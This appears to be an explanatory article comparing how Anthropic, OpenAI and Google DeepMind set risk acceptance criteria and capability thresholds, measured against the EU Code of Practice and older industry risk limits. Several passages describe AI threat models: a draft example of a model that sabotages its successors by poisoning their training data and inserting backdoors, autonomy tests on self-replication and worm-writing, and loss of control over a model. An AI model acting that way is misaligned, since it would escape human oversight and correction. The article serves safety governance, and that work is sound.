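# Risk Acceptance Criteria in AI Developers' Safety Frameworks, Measured Against the EU Code of Practice

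## Risk acceptance criteria, capability thresholds and developer safety frameworks

A risk acceptance criterion is a rule, set in advance, for deciding whether a given level of risk is tolerable. An activity that fails the criterion must be made safer before it goes ahead, or stopped. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and heavy industry have used such rules for decades, but they are new to AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first policies on severe risks in 2023 and 2024. Those policies mostly described what a dangerous model could do, and they gave no figure for how much risk is too much. In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice, in which it asks developers to write down acceptance criteria.

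### Risk, residual risk and acceptance

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) points out that the international standard for medical devices uses nearly the same words. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk more loosely as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers gains as well as losses. The narrower definition is more useful for severe harm from AI.

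Neither probability nor severity has to be a number. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, allow for exact figures, ranges such as 1 to 5%, and words such as "likely" or "severe". Severity can refer to deaths, money lost, or an event such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. The two components cannot always be reduced to a single figure. A 1 in 100 chance of ten deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a thousand deaths both have an expected toll of 0.1 deaths, but a regulator might accept one and refuse the other. Regulators usually set limits on deaths as several pairs of probability and severity for different sizes of accident.

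Safeguards reduce risk but seldom remove it, and the risk that remains is called residual risk. In the standard procedure, an organisation estimates the risk, compares the estimate with its criterion, adds safeguards if the estimate is too high, and then estimates again. It finally decides whether to accept the residual risk.

The criterion can take several forms. The most direct is a risk threshold, a limit stated as a probability and severity of harm. Other forms set no such limit and allow an operator to proceed if, for instance, it uses the best available technology or the people exposed have consented. Koessler and colleagues argue for settling the criterion beforehand because a company with money at stake has a strong incentive to find the risk acceptable in hindsight. They concede that a fixed limit also tempts companies to produce artificially low estimates.

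### Limits in older industries

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator for workplace safety, has published some of the best-known limits. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which HSE published in 2001, sorts risks into three regions. HSE rules out activities in the unacceptable region whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons. The broadly acceptable region contains risks that people treat as trivial in daily life. The tolerable region lies between these two and contains risks that people put up with for the sake of jobs, electricity or convenience, on the understanding that somebody has assessed the risk properly, reviews it periodically, and keeps what remains "as low as reasonably practicable". In practice, an operator must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

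HSE considers a yearly risk of death to an individual above 1 in 1,000 unacceptable for all but fairly exceptional groups of workers. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. HSE considers a yearly risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable for both workers and the public.

Suppose a planned chemical plant would expose its neighbours to a 1 in 5,000 chance of death each year. This exceeds the limit for the public, so the plant cannot open as designed. The operator adds containment and alarms, which lower the estimated risk to 1 in 50,000. This residual risk falls in the tolerable region, so the plant may run, but the operator must still add any further safeguard that is reasonably practicable.

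HSE based its limit for large accidents on the case of Canvey Island, a group of industrial installations on the Thames, and did not calculate this or its other limits from first principles. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to the surrounding population, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE turned that political judgement into a numerical rule that others can apply and dispute. Under the rule, an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

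HSE also calls its figures guidelines, to be read with common sense, so even a mature acceptance criterion leaves some of the judgement to people. It remarks that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers. The public's risk of death from gas in the home was lower still, at about 1 in 1.5 million a year, within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants at risk.

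The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals in 1986, restated in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk* (2024), under which a normally operating nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer that people nearby face from all other causes. The US aviation limit looks stricter. Failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, which Ziosi and colleagues convert to roughly once in 114,155 years of aircraft operation.

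### Capability thresholds

AI developers have mostly used capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a described level of model ability that triggers an if-then rule. If a model can do X, the developer must strengthen its safeguards to Y before going further, or halt.

For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. If a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy such a weapon, Anthropic had to raise its protections to a prescribed standard. These include protections against both misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

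A limit on risk sets how probable and how severe a harm may be, whatever the model can do, while a capability threshold specifies a level of capability without giving the probability of harm.

A model's capability can be a poor measure of its risk. For example, the risk from a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen also depends on how many people want to make one, how competent they are, whether they can access the model, and how well society has prepared for an outbreak. Two models with identical test scores could therefore carry very different risks if one is available only through a closely monitored service and anybody can download the other.

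Developers can test for capabilities, which was still a good reason to choose them. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues judged estimates of AI risk still highly unreliable and advised companies to base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds for the time being. But they wanted companies to derive those thresholds from a limit on risk. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, then map the pathways from a model's abilities to actual harm. It would look for the level of ability at which the estimated risk passes the limit unless safeguards are added, and that level would become the capability threshold. The NRC offers a partial precedent, since it uses its safety goals to judge which requirements nuclear plants in general should meet.

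A capability threshold that a company sets in this way includes a judgement about risk. A threshold based on expert intuition may also reflect such a judgement, but an outsider cannot check it. Ziosi and colleagues compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international standards and found the thresholds "only implicitly connected to risk". The policies often did not map capabilities to likelihoods or consequences. It was also unclear whether the same tier in two fields, such as weapons and automated AI research, represented the same amount of risk. Capability thresholds are still the most common form of acceptance criteria in frontier AI, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

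Many thresholds also depend on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already pose. Its size varies with the baseline. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's compares with a world without generative AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* treats this variety of baselines as a problem. If every developer measured its new model against the models already on sale, each could find its own addition small while the total risk kept rising. A baseline fixed in 2021 does not rise as new models are released.

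### Safety frameworks

Capability thresholds appear in safety frameworks. A safety framework, whatever its title, is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to 2023, when METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced it and the first company adopted such a policy. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

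METR identified nine elements that recur in these documents. They include capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment or development, rules on how and when to test, and arrangements for oversight and for updating the policy. Six of the twelve frameworks contain all nine elements, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nine frameworks have capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

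The three developers use different vocabularies for much the same structure. The examples below come from the versions in force in late 2025.

| Developer | Safety framework | Name for its thresholds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability Thresholds, each with matching Required Safeguards | Significant help for people with basic technical training in obtaining and deploying CBRN weapons |
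| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | High and Critical | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) | Help for actors with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm at severe scale |

Anthropic also grades safeguards, in steps it calls AI Safety Levels (ASL), which it modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches High, and also during development for one that reaches Critical, whether or not it plans to release the model. Google DeepMind defines a CCL as a level at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its example in the table refers to "expected harm", which is a risk term, so the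 two kinds of threshold are less distinct in practice than in their definitions.

### The EU AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), although a company can contest the classification. *Article 55* requires these companies to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. It sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Companies can meet these duties by signing and following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission says gives them less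 paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all signatories. The Code's safety and security chapter lets each company define its own acceptance criteria and, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises it, requires the company to go ahead only when the risks meet them.

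The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, would spend the first year treating signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now restrict a model's access to the European market and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts these fines at up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

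### Criterion or trigger

An if-then threshold can be part of a risk acceptance criterion or only a trigger for further work. The threshold and its safeguards together form an acceptance criterion, even without a number, if the framework specifies safeguards strong enough to make the residual risk acceptable and the developer commits to withholding any model that lacks them. The threshold is only a trigger if crossing it obliges the developer to do more testing and add protections, but managers decide afterwards, case by case, whether the remaining risk is tolerable. In that case, the acceptance criterion is set elsewhere or does not exist.

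The wording of the frameworks does not always make clear whether the early thresholds set the level of acceptable risk or only determined when a developer had to do more. Anthropic intended its required safeguards to reduce risk to "acceptable levels", and OpenAI would release a High model once it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Both phrases suggest a limit on residual risk, but neither defines it.

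## What the EU Code of Practice asks for

A company that signs the Code of Practice must define acceptable risk for its own models in writing and hold each model to that definition. The rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, one of the Code's three chapters. Independent experts, appointed by the Commission as chairs and vice-chairs, drafted the chapter over nine months, assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

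According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025), companies that follow the Code receive a "presumption of conformity", meaning that EU regulators will assume they comply with the AI Act. But the Code's objectives, reproduced in full in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs, state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office can therefore still question a signatory's criteria.

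### How a company reaches a decision

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the EU market. It identifies the systemic risks the model could pose and writes scenarios of how each might come about. It then analyses each risk using tests of the model, published research, records of past incidents and risk modelling, which means tracing the pathways from the model to the harm. From this material, the signatory estimates the probability and severity of harm under Measure 3.4. It then decides under Measure 4.1 whether the risk is acceptable, and Measure 4.2 sets out what it may do next. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory adds safeguards and starts the assessment again.

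Every signatory has to assess four "specified" systemic risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk covers attacks and accidents that a model makes possible, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors.
- Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
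- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at decision-makers with a lot at stake.

For these four, a signatory must define systemic risk tiers, the Code's term for measurable levels of capability that help decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples range from major accidents to concentration of power. If tiers do not suit one of these other risks, the signatory may use another kind of acceptance criterion.

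### The seven elements

The requirements on risk acceptance are spread across four measures in the chapter. Measure 1.1(2) lists what a safety framework must contain, Measures 4.1 and 4.2 cover the decision to accept risk, and Measure 7.2 covers the Model Report, a document that the company writes for the AI Office about each model. This reference groups the requirements into seven elements, a grouping that does not appear in the Code.

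| Element | What the company has to provide | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tiers | Measurable tiers defined by capabilities, at least one of which the model has not reached | 4.1 |
| 2. Decision rule | An account of how the tiers decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable | 4.1 |
| 3. Justification | Reasons why this use of the tiers ensures acceptable risk | 4.1, 7.2 |
| 4. Safety margin | An allowance for changes in the source of the risk, errors in assessment and failing safeguards | 4.1, 7.2 |
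| 5. Safeguards for each tier | A high-level description of the protections needed once a model reaches the tier | 1.1(2) |
| 6. Timeline estimates | Estimates of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far, with assumptions and uncertainties | 1.1(2) |
| 7. Proceeding only if risk is acceptable | A commitment not to develop, release or use a model whose risk is unacceptable | 4.2 |

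**Tiers.** A tier's definition must refer to what a model can do. A company may add other metrics, such as risk estimates or the model's propensities (how it tends to behave, such as a tendency to deceive), but these cannot replace capabilities. The chapter does not define "measurable". Since one tier must always lie above the model's current level, a company whose model reaches the top tier has to define a higher one.

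**Decision rule.** In addition to listing tiers, a company needs a rule for deciding whether to accept each risk and the overall risk. For instance, a model in the second cyber tier might be acceptable only if its safeguards have withstood a month of attacks by outside testers. The overall risk needs its own rule because a model could be barely acceptable on each of four risks but too dangerous overall. Measure 4.1 contains no method for combining a biological risk with a cyber risk.

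**Justification.** In the European Commission's glossary to the chapter, a tier "corresponds to a certain level of systemic risk". The glossary also adopts the AI Act's definition of risk, which covers both probability and severity. So if a company has a tier for models that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it should be able to explain how likely and how severe an attack would be at that tier, and why its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. A justification that covers only capabilities would not show whether the risk is acceptable.

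The framework contains the general argument, and the Model Report must justify in detail why the risks from the particular model are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, the report must also describe how the company decided to proceed and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the company has grounds to update the report.

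**Safety margin.** The Code requires a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" but doesn't specify its size. Suppose a company sets its next cyber tier at 60 solved tasks in a set of 100 hacking exercises, and its new model solves 53. With a margin of ten tasks, the company would treat the model as having reached the tier, because testers may have failed to draw out everything the model can do (under-elicitation) and users may later give it better tools. The margin also has to allow for safeguards becoming less effective. A filter that stopped 99% of dangerous requests in testing may stop fewer once attackers have spent months looking for ways around it. The company should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The Model Report has to include details of the margins the company used.

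The company has to describe the safeguards for each risk tier before a model reaches it, so that the AI Office can later compare the plan with the protections in place. The safeguards include security measures against theft of the model and safety measures such as filters, training the model to refuse certain requests, and restricting access to vetted users.

**Timeline estimates.** For each risk with tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys or forecasts produced with other companies. It must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. After releasing a model, it must also use best efforts to gather information that would improve the estimates. METR (2025) gave timelines their own heading in a template framework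 based mainly on the Code.

**Proceeding only if risk is acceptable.** Measure 4.2 allows a company to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if the risk is acceptable, so it can stop the company from continuing to train a model or using it in-house. Without this commitment, a tier would only trigger further work. If a risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably soon become so, the company must take appropriate measures before it proceeds. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

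### What the Code leaves open

The Code sets no level of acceptable risk and gives no figure like HSE's limits for any of the four specified risks. Two companies could tolerate very different risks of a biological attack and both satisfy Measure 4.1, as long as each described and justified its criteria and the AI Office accepted the reasons.

CSET accepts that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk but, like Koessler and colleagues, stresses the value of choosing it beforehand. The Code only partly protects against later adjustments. A company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, which is late in development, and may update it afterwards. Measure 1.3 requires a changelog describing how and why the framework has changed, and the framework must remain at least state-of-the-art. No provision expressly forbids a company to loosen a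 criterion, but a company that did so would have to explain the change to the AI Office.

Companies may also avoid numbers, because Measure 3.4 allows qualitative and semi-quantitative estimates as well as quantitative ones. A company can rate a risk "moderate" or "critical", place it in a matrix as unlikely but high in impact, or give a percentage range for the probability and a range in euros for the damage. Words are easier to defend than figures when evidence is limited, as it often is for risks from AI. But one company's "unlikely" might mean 1% and another's 20%, and an outsider could not tell whether either had kept to its own limit.

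These estimates are only loosely connected to the tiers. Measure 3.4 concerns probability and severity, while the tiers in Measure 4.1 describe capabilities. The company has to take its risk analysis into account when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but the measure does not specify how. CSET describes this step as comparing the risk estimates with the predefined criteria, which is more specific than the text. A company could estimate a risk as "moderate", find that the model is in the second tier, and base its decision on the tier. It would then have to explain, mainly in its justification, how the estimate relates to the tier.

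A capability threshold can satisfy the first element, tiers, because the Code defines tiers by capability. For example, Anthropic's threshold for CBRN weapons describes something a model can do, so it can serve as a tier if the company can measure that capability. The older frameworks therefore come closest to the Code on tiers. They are likely to differ more on the other elements, especially the decision rule, the justification and the margin.

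Under the Code, a company that sets a limit on risk must still define capability tiers for the four specified risks. This would apply even to a company that resolved never to accept more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that its model contributes to an attack killing 50 people. That limit would be a clearer acceptance criterion than most, and the company could use it in its decision rule.

The Code describes the tiers, the margin and the safeguards as "appropriate", which its glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. This definition lets companies adopt better methods as they appear, but leaves room for them and the AI Office to disagree about what is enough. A framework must also describe whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on a company's decision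 and through what process, but the Code does not guarantee governments a say.

### How the wording changed

The European Commission published the second draft of the Code on 19 December 2024 and the third in March 2025. The drafters had received 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second. In the second and third drafts, they added notes explaining what they had changed and why. These notes are a useful record of the objections, although the drafters attribute them to "providers" or "stakeholders" and do not name companies. The final text, from July 2025, has no such notes.

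The table compares the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) with the final chapter.

| Provision | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the tiers | Capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, scale and type of use, or a combination | Capabilities, propensities, harmful outcomes or scenarios, expected harm, quantitative risk estimates, or a combination | Capabilities, with other metrics as optional additions |
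| Tier that every set must include | One at which the risk is unacceptable | One at which the risk is unacceptable | One that the model has not reached |
| Safety margin | "Considerable" | "Sufficiently wide" | "Appropriate" |
| Safeguards in the framework | As much detail as the science allows, including likely limitations | As much detail as the science allows, including foreseeable limitations | A high-level description |
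| Timeline estimates | Every tier not yet reached, with milestones on the way | Every tier that depends on capabilities the company's models do not yet have | The next tier for each risk |

The largest change concerns the unacceptable tier, the level at which a company would consider a risk unacceptable, at least without adequate safeguards. Both drafts required companies to name one. The third draft gave two examples, whose content the drafters did not endorse. In the example on cyber offence, a model reached the unacceptable tier if it could completely automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. Before a model reached that tier, the company would need security at SL4, the second-highest of five levels that the research organisation RAND has defined for protecting model weights. According to the example, such protections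 did not yet exist.

The other illustration concerned loss of control. Its unacceptable tier was a model that sabotages its successors by poisoning their training data and inserting backdoors. No safeguard would make this tier acceptable, so the company would have to keep its models from reaching it. Under the final text, the company would have to define the tier by what a model is able to do rather than what it does, and could add the behaviour as a further condition.

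The final text does not require companies to label any tier "unacceptable". A company must have a tier above its current model's, but that tier might only call for stronger safeguards. The decision rule then has to set the limit of acceptable risk, which makes it easier for a company to publish tiers that don't show where that limit is.

The tiers also became harder to compare. Under the second draft, companies were to define them, where possible, on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The drafters removed this from the third draft because it contradicted companies' freedom to define tiers in different ways. They also made tiers compulsory only for a selected list of risks, after feedback that tiers did not suit every kind of risk. The final text's four specified risks derive from that list.

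In the third draft, the European Commission still required companies to produce risk estimates they could compare with their acceptance criteria and, for the selected risks, to use best efforts to define quantitative indicators of how close a model was to each tier. The final Measure 3.4 contains neither requirement. Their removal and the new definition of tiers loosened the connection between estimated risk and the decision to accept it.

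The drafters narrowed the requirement for timeline estimates twice. Stakeholders objected that outcomes, such as widespread economic damage, are harder to predict than capabilities, so the third draft required forecasts only of capabilities and allowed companies to pool their estimates. The final text requires an estimate only for the next tier. This is a reasonable concession, since forecasts several tiers ahead would be mostly guesswork, but a company with fast-improving models might pass two tiers within the period it had planned for.

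The adjective describing the safety margin became weaker with each version, while the list of things the margin must cover grew. The European Commission's second draft mentioned under-elicitation, improvements after deployment and general uncertainty in the evidence. The third draft added doubts about how well safeguards work now and will work later, and the final text covers all of these.

The commitment on proceeding became firmer. In the third draft, companies committed to using the comparison between risk and criteria "to inform the decision" on whether to go ahead, and their frameworks had to describe the conditions under which they would stop. Under Measure 4.2 of the final text, they may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. The second draft also envisaged halting a model whose risk was below the unacceptable level but not "appropriately" mitigated, and in the third draft companies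 committed to reducing acceptable risks further, as appropriate, which is similar to HSE's rule for risks in the tolerable region. The final text dropped this obligation, so a company may go ahead once it has found the risk acceptable.

The second draft had numerical targets for several of these provisions. For example, companies were to define an unacceptable tier for 100% of identified risks and provide timelines for 100% of the tiers they had not reached. The drafters dropped all these indicators from the third draft and relied on stricter reporting. When they explained two of the deletions, both from measures on gathering evidence, they noted that companies could game the indicators.

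Companies objected most clearly to the reporting duties. The first draft required the report to the AI Office to match what the company used internally for its decision. Some respondents opposed this as onerous, and the drafters recognised that it might lead legal departments to demand strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. The second draft required only the reasoning and information behind the decision. Providers also worried that submitting the report before release would look like asking for permission, so the drafters made it due when the model reaches the market.

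Providers also objected to publishing Model Reports, arguing that it was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. The second draft still required companies to publish their frameworks and their Model Reports or similar documents, with redactions. By the third draft, the European Commission had reduced this to relevant information "where necessary" for assessing and mitigating systemic risks. In its response, *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, welcomed the third draft's measure on acceptance criteria because the measure made the process behind release decisions more transparent. But it objected that the draft reduced transparency requirements overall, which it considered a concern for smaller developers and others.

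### What the AI Office and the public see

A company must give the AI Office its complete framework and every update, unredacted, within five business days of confirming them. It must provide the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with redactions only where national security laws require them. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must provide an interim report without delay that includes its justification for accepting the risk and the details of the safety margins. So the AI Office should have the company's reasons for accepting the risk around the time of release, even if the detailed test results come later.

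Under Measure 10.2, companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the safeguards and the risk assessment results.

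A company does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This broadly means that the model scores no higher on relevant tests and raises no materially different risks, so a new model that outperforms all earlier ones is unlikely to qualify. The reference can be a model that passed a full assessment under the Code, or one already on the market before the Code appeared, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If all of a company's models qualify, it does not have to publish a summary of its framework either.

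CSET criticised these limits for significantly reducing public scrutiny of companies' safety practices. The limits also restrict what an outsider can conclude from a published framework. Measure 10.2 does not list tiers, margins or timeline estimates among the required contents of a framework summary. If a company's public framework has no timeline estimates, the company may have failed to make any, or it may have given them only to the AI Office.

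## 2023: the first frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. Both came out more than a year and a half before the final Code, so neither company broke a rule where its text falls short of the seven elements.

Both companies limited their frameworks to catastrophes. Anthropic (2023) described these as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) uses the same damage figure, or "many individuals" being killed or severely harmed. These definitions cover severity, but neither company stated how probable such a catastrophe would have to be before it became unacceptable.

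### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

An AI Safety Level is mainly a set of safeguards, but Anthropic also used the label for the models that need them. ASL-1 was for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its current model, in ASL-2, for models with early signs of dangerous abilities. Such a model might give information about biological weapons that a search engine could not find, but too unreliably to be useful. A model reached ASL-3 if it crossed either of two thresholds:

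- **Misuse:** access to the model would substantially increase the risk that somebody deliberately causes a catastrophe, compared with access to search engines and textbooks.
- **Autonomy:** the model passes at least half of a set of tasks that are simpler steps towards copying itself and surviving in the real world.

Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

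The autonomy threshold was much more precise. Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks, such as writing a simple worm that spreads to poorly secured machines. Each task was meant to take a human expert about two to eight hours. The model had ten attempts at each task, with a budget of roughly $1,000 per attempt. A single success counted as a pass because Anthropic reasoned that developers could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher without difficulty.

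Anthropic had no comparable test for misuse. It was still working with biosecurity experts to decide which abilities would push the risk "past an unacceptable threshold". So it intended to derive its capability threshold from a limit on risk, as Koessler and colleagues later recommended, but had not yet set that limit.

In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) found the misuse threshold too vague to verify because experts could easily disagree about what counts as a significant increase. They also criticised Anthropic's early sketch of ASL-4, which a model might reach once AI had become the main source of national security risk in an area such as biological weapons. They took this to mean that the risk from AI would equal the risk from all other sources. One estimate put the yearly chance of a bioweapons disaster killing over 1,000 people, without AI, at more than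 1%. Other industries' limits for accidents of that size range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year, so the sketch was at least 100 times more tolerant than the most lenient of them.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the sketch described risk before safeguards, and an ASL-4 model would have needed much stronger safeguards than an ASL-3 model. But a model just short of ASL-4 would have posed nearly as much risk with only ASL-3 safeguards.

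### Safeguards or a pause

Each level had containment measures, which Anthropic had to have in place before training such a model, and deployment measures, required before anyone used it, including Anthropic's own staff. Containment at ASL-3 mostly meant security strong enough that criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers were unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and states could not steal them without significant expense. Deployment required, among other things, that world-class experts spend at least many dozens of hours on each subject attacking the model with its safeguards on, and fail to extract information that "significantly enables catastrophic misuse".

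If a model in training triggered an ASL-3 test and the containment measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue. Otherwise it would pause training and investigate. What happened next depended on the findings:

- If the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to ASL-3, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before resuming.
- If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the containment measures were in place.
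- If the model had already passed the real threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

Anthropic also planned to stop offering a model to new customers, and to check existing uses for serious risks, if it discovered that the model was more capable than its tests had shown.

The deployment rule came close to an acceptance criterion because it set a limit on residual risk, expressed as a test result. Anthropic promised to withhold an ASL-3 model "until thorough red-teaming finds no risk of catastrophe". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The containment rule, by contrast, allowed training once Anthropic had taken the listed security measures, without any estimate of the remaining risk. Anthropic acknowledged that a stolen ASL-3 model in the wrong hands would still pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

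*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, an essay from October 2023, criticized this gap. It argued that ASL-3 security left a significant chance of model theft by Russia or China, and that without a limit on risk, nobody could judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. It proposed that risk managers, AI experts and forecasters estimate the yearly likelihood of theft by particular states and of a catastrophe following it. Such estimates would have been rough, but without them Anthropic could show only that it had followed its list of safeguards.

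In the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic described the original as a commitment to measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". The 2023 commitment to pause was narrower and applied whenever Anthropic could not "comply with the safety procedures" for a level.

### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic committed to testing its models during training after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It also committed to testing every three months, because fine-tuning and new tools can make a model more capable without another large training run.

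A model could still pass a dangerous threshold between two tests. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger early, aiming for the real threshold to be at six times the effective compute of the trigger. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units, and the test triggers at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units and finds nothing. The next test comes at four times that compute, 396 units, and triggers. The model's effective compute could still grow by about half before reaching 600, which leaves time to finish the tests while training continues. With a fourfold buffer, the model would already be almost at the threshold.

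The buffer is only part of a safety margin in the Code's sense, because it covers growth in the model's abilities between tests but not errors in assessment or failing safeguards. (The fourfold testing interval does not count towards the margin, because the European Commission separately requires "trigger points" at which companies run lighter tests.) Anthropic allowed for assessment errors in other ways: one success in ten attempts was enough to pass a task, and a model counted as ASL-3 if further training at less than 1% of the original training cost would make it dangerous.

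Neither the buffer nor these rules accounted for safeguards becoming less effective. Anthropic did promise to fix newly discovered ways around its safeguards promptly, for example within half the time in which a catastrophe could realistically occur. But this promise would not have required stronger safeguards before release.

Anthropic also had trouble measuring the buffer. It chose the 50% pass mark on the autonomy tasks to provide the buffer, but gave no calculation connecting half the tasks to a factor of six. In a review of its first year under the policy, the company admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It could not predict the buffer with confidence using the techniques it had, so it relied on observations and rough predictions. Some tests also lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as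 prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew.

Anthropic's tests might not always give early warning of a dangerous ability. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, notes that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. If a dangerous ability emerged as quickly, a test at one-sixth of the compute might find no sign of it, however well Anthropic had designed the test. SaferAI considered Anthropic's interval between tests, a fourfold increase in compute, potentially unsafe and preferred OpenAI's twofold interval.

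### OpenAI's scores before and after mitigation

OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. They roughly match the four specified risks in the Code. OpenAI scored each category as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and described its definitions of the upper three levels as "speculative". The table gives the definitions for CBRN threats and what OpenAI was allowed to do with a model at each level after mitigation.

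| Score | What the model can do | What OpenAI could do after mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Provide information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | Release it |
| Medium | Give existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | Release it |
| High | Enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or meaningfully help anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a threat | Develop it further, but not release it |
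| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, meaningfully help anyone to create a known one, or carry out the whole production process without human intervention | Neither release it nor develop it further, except to make it safer |

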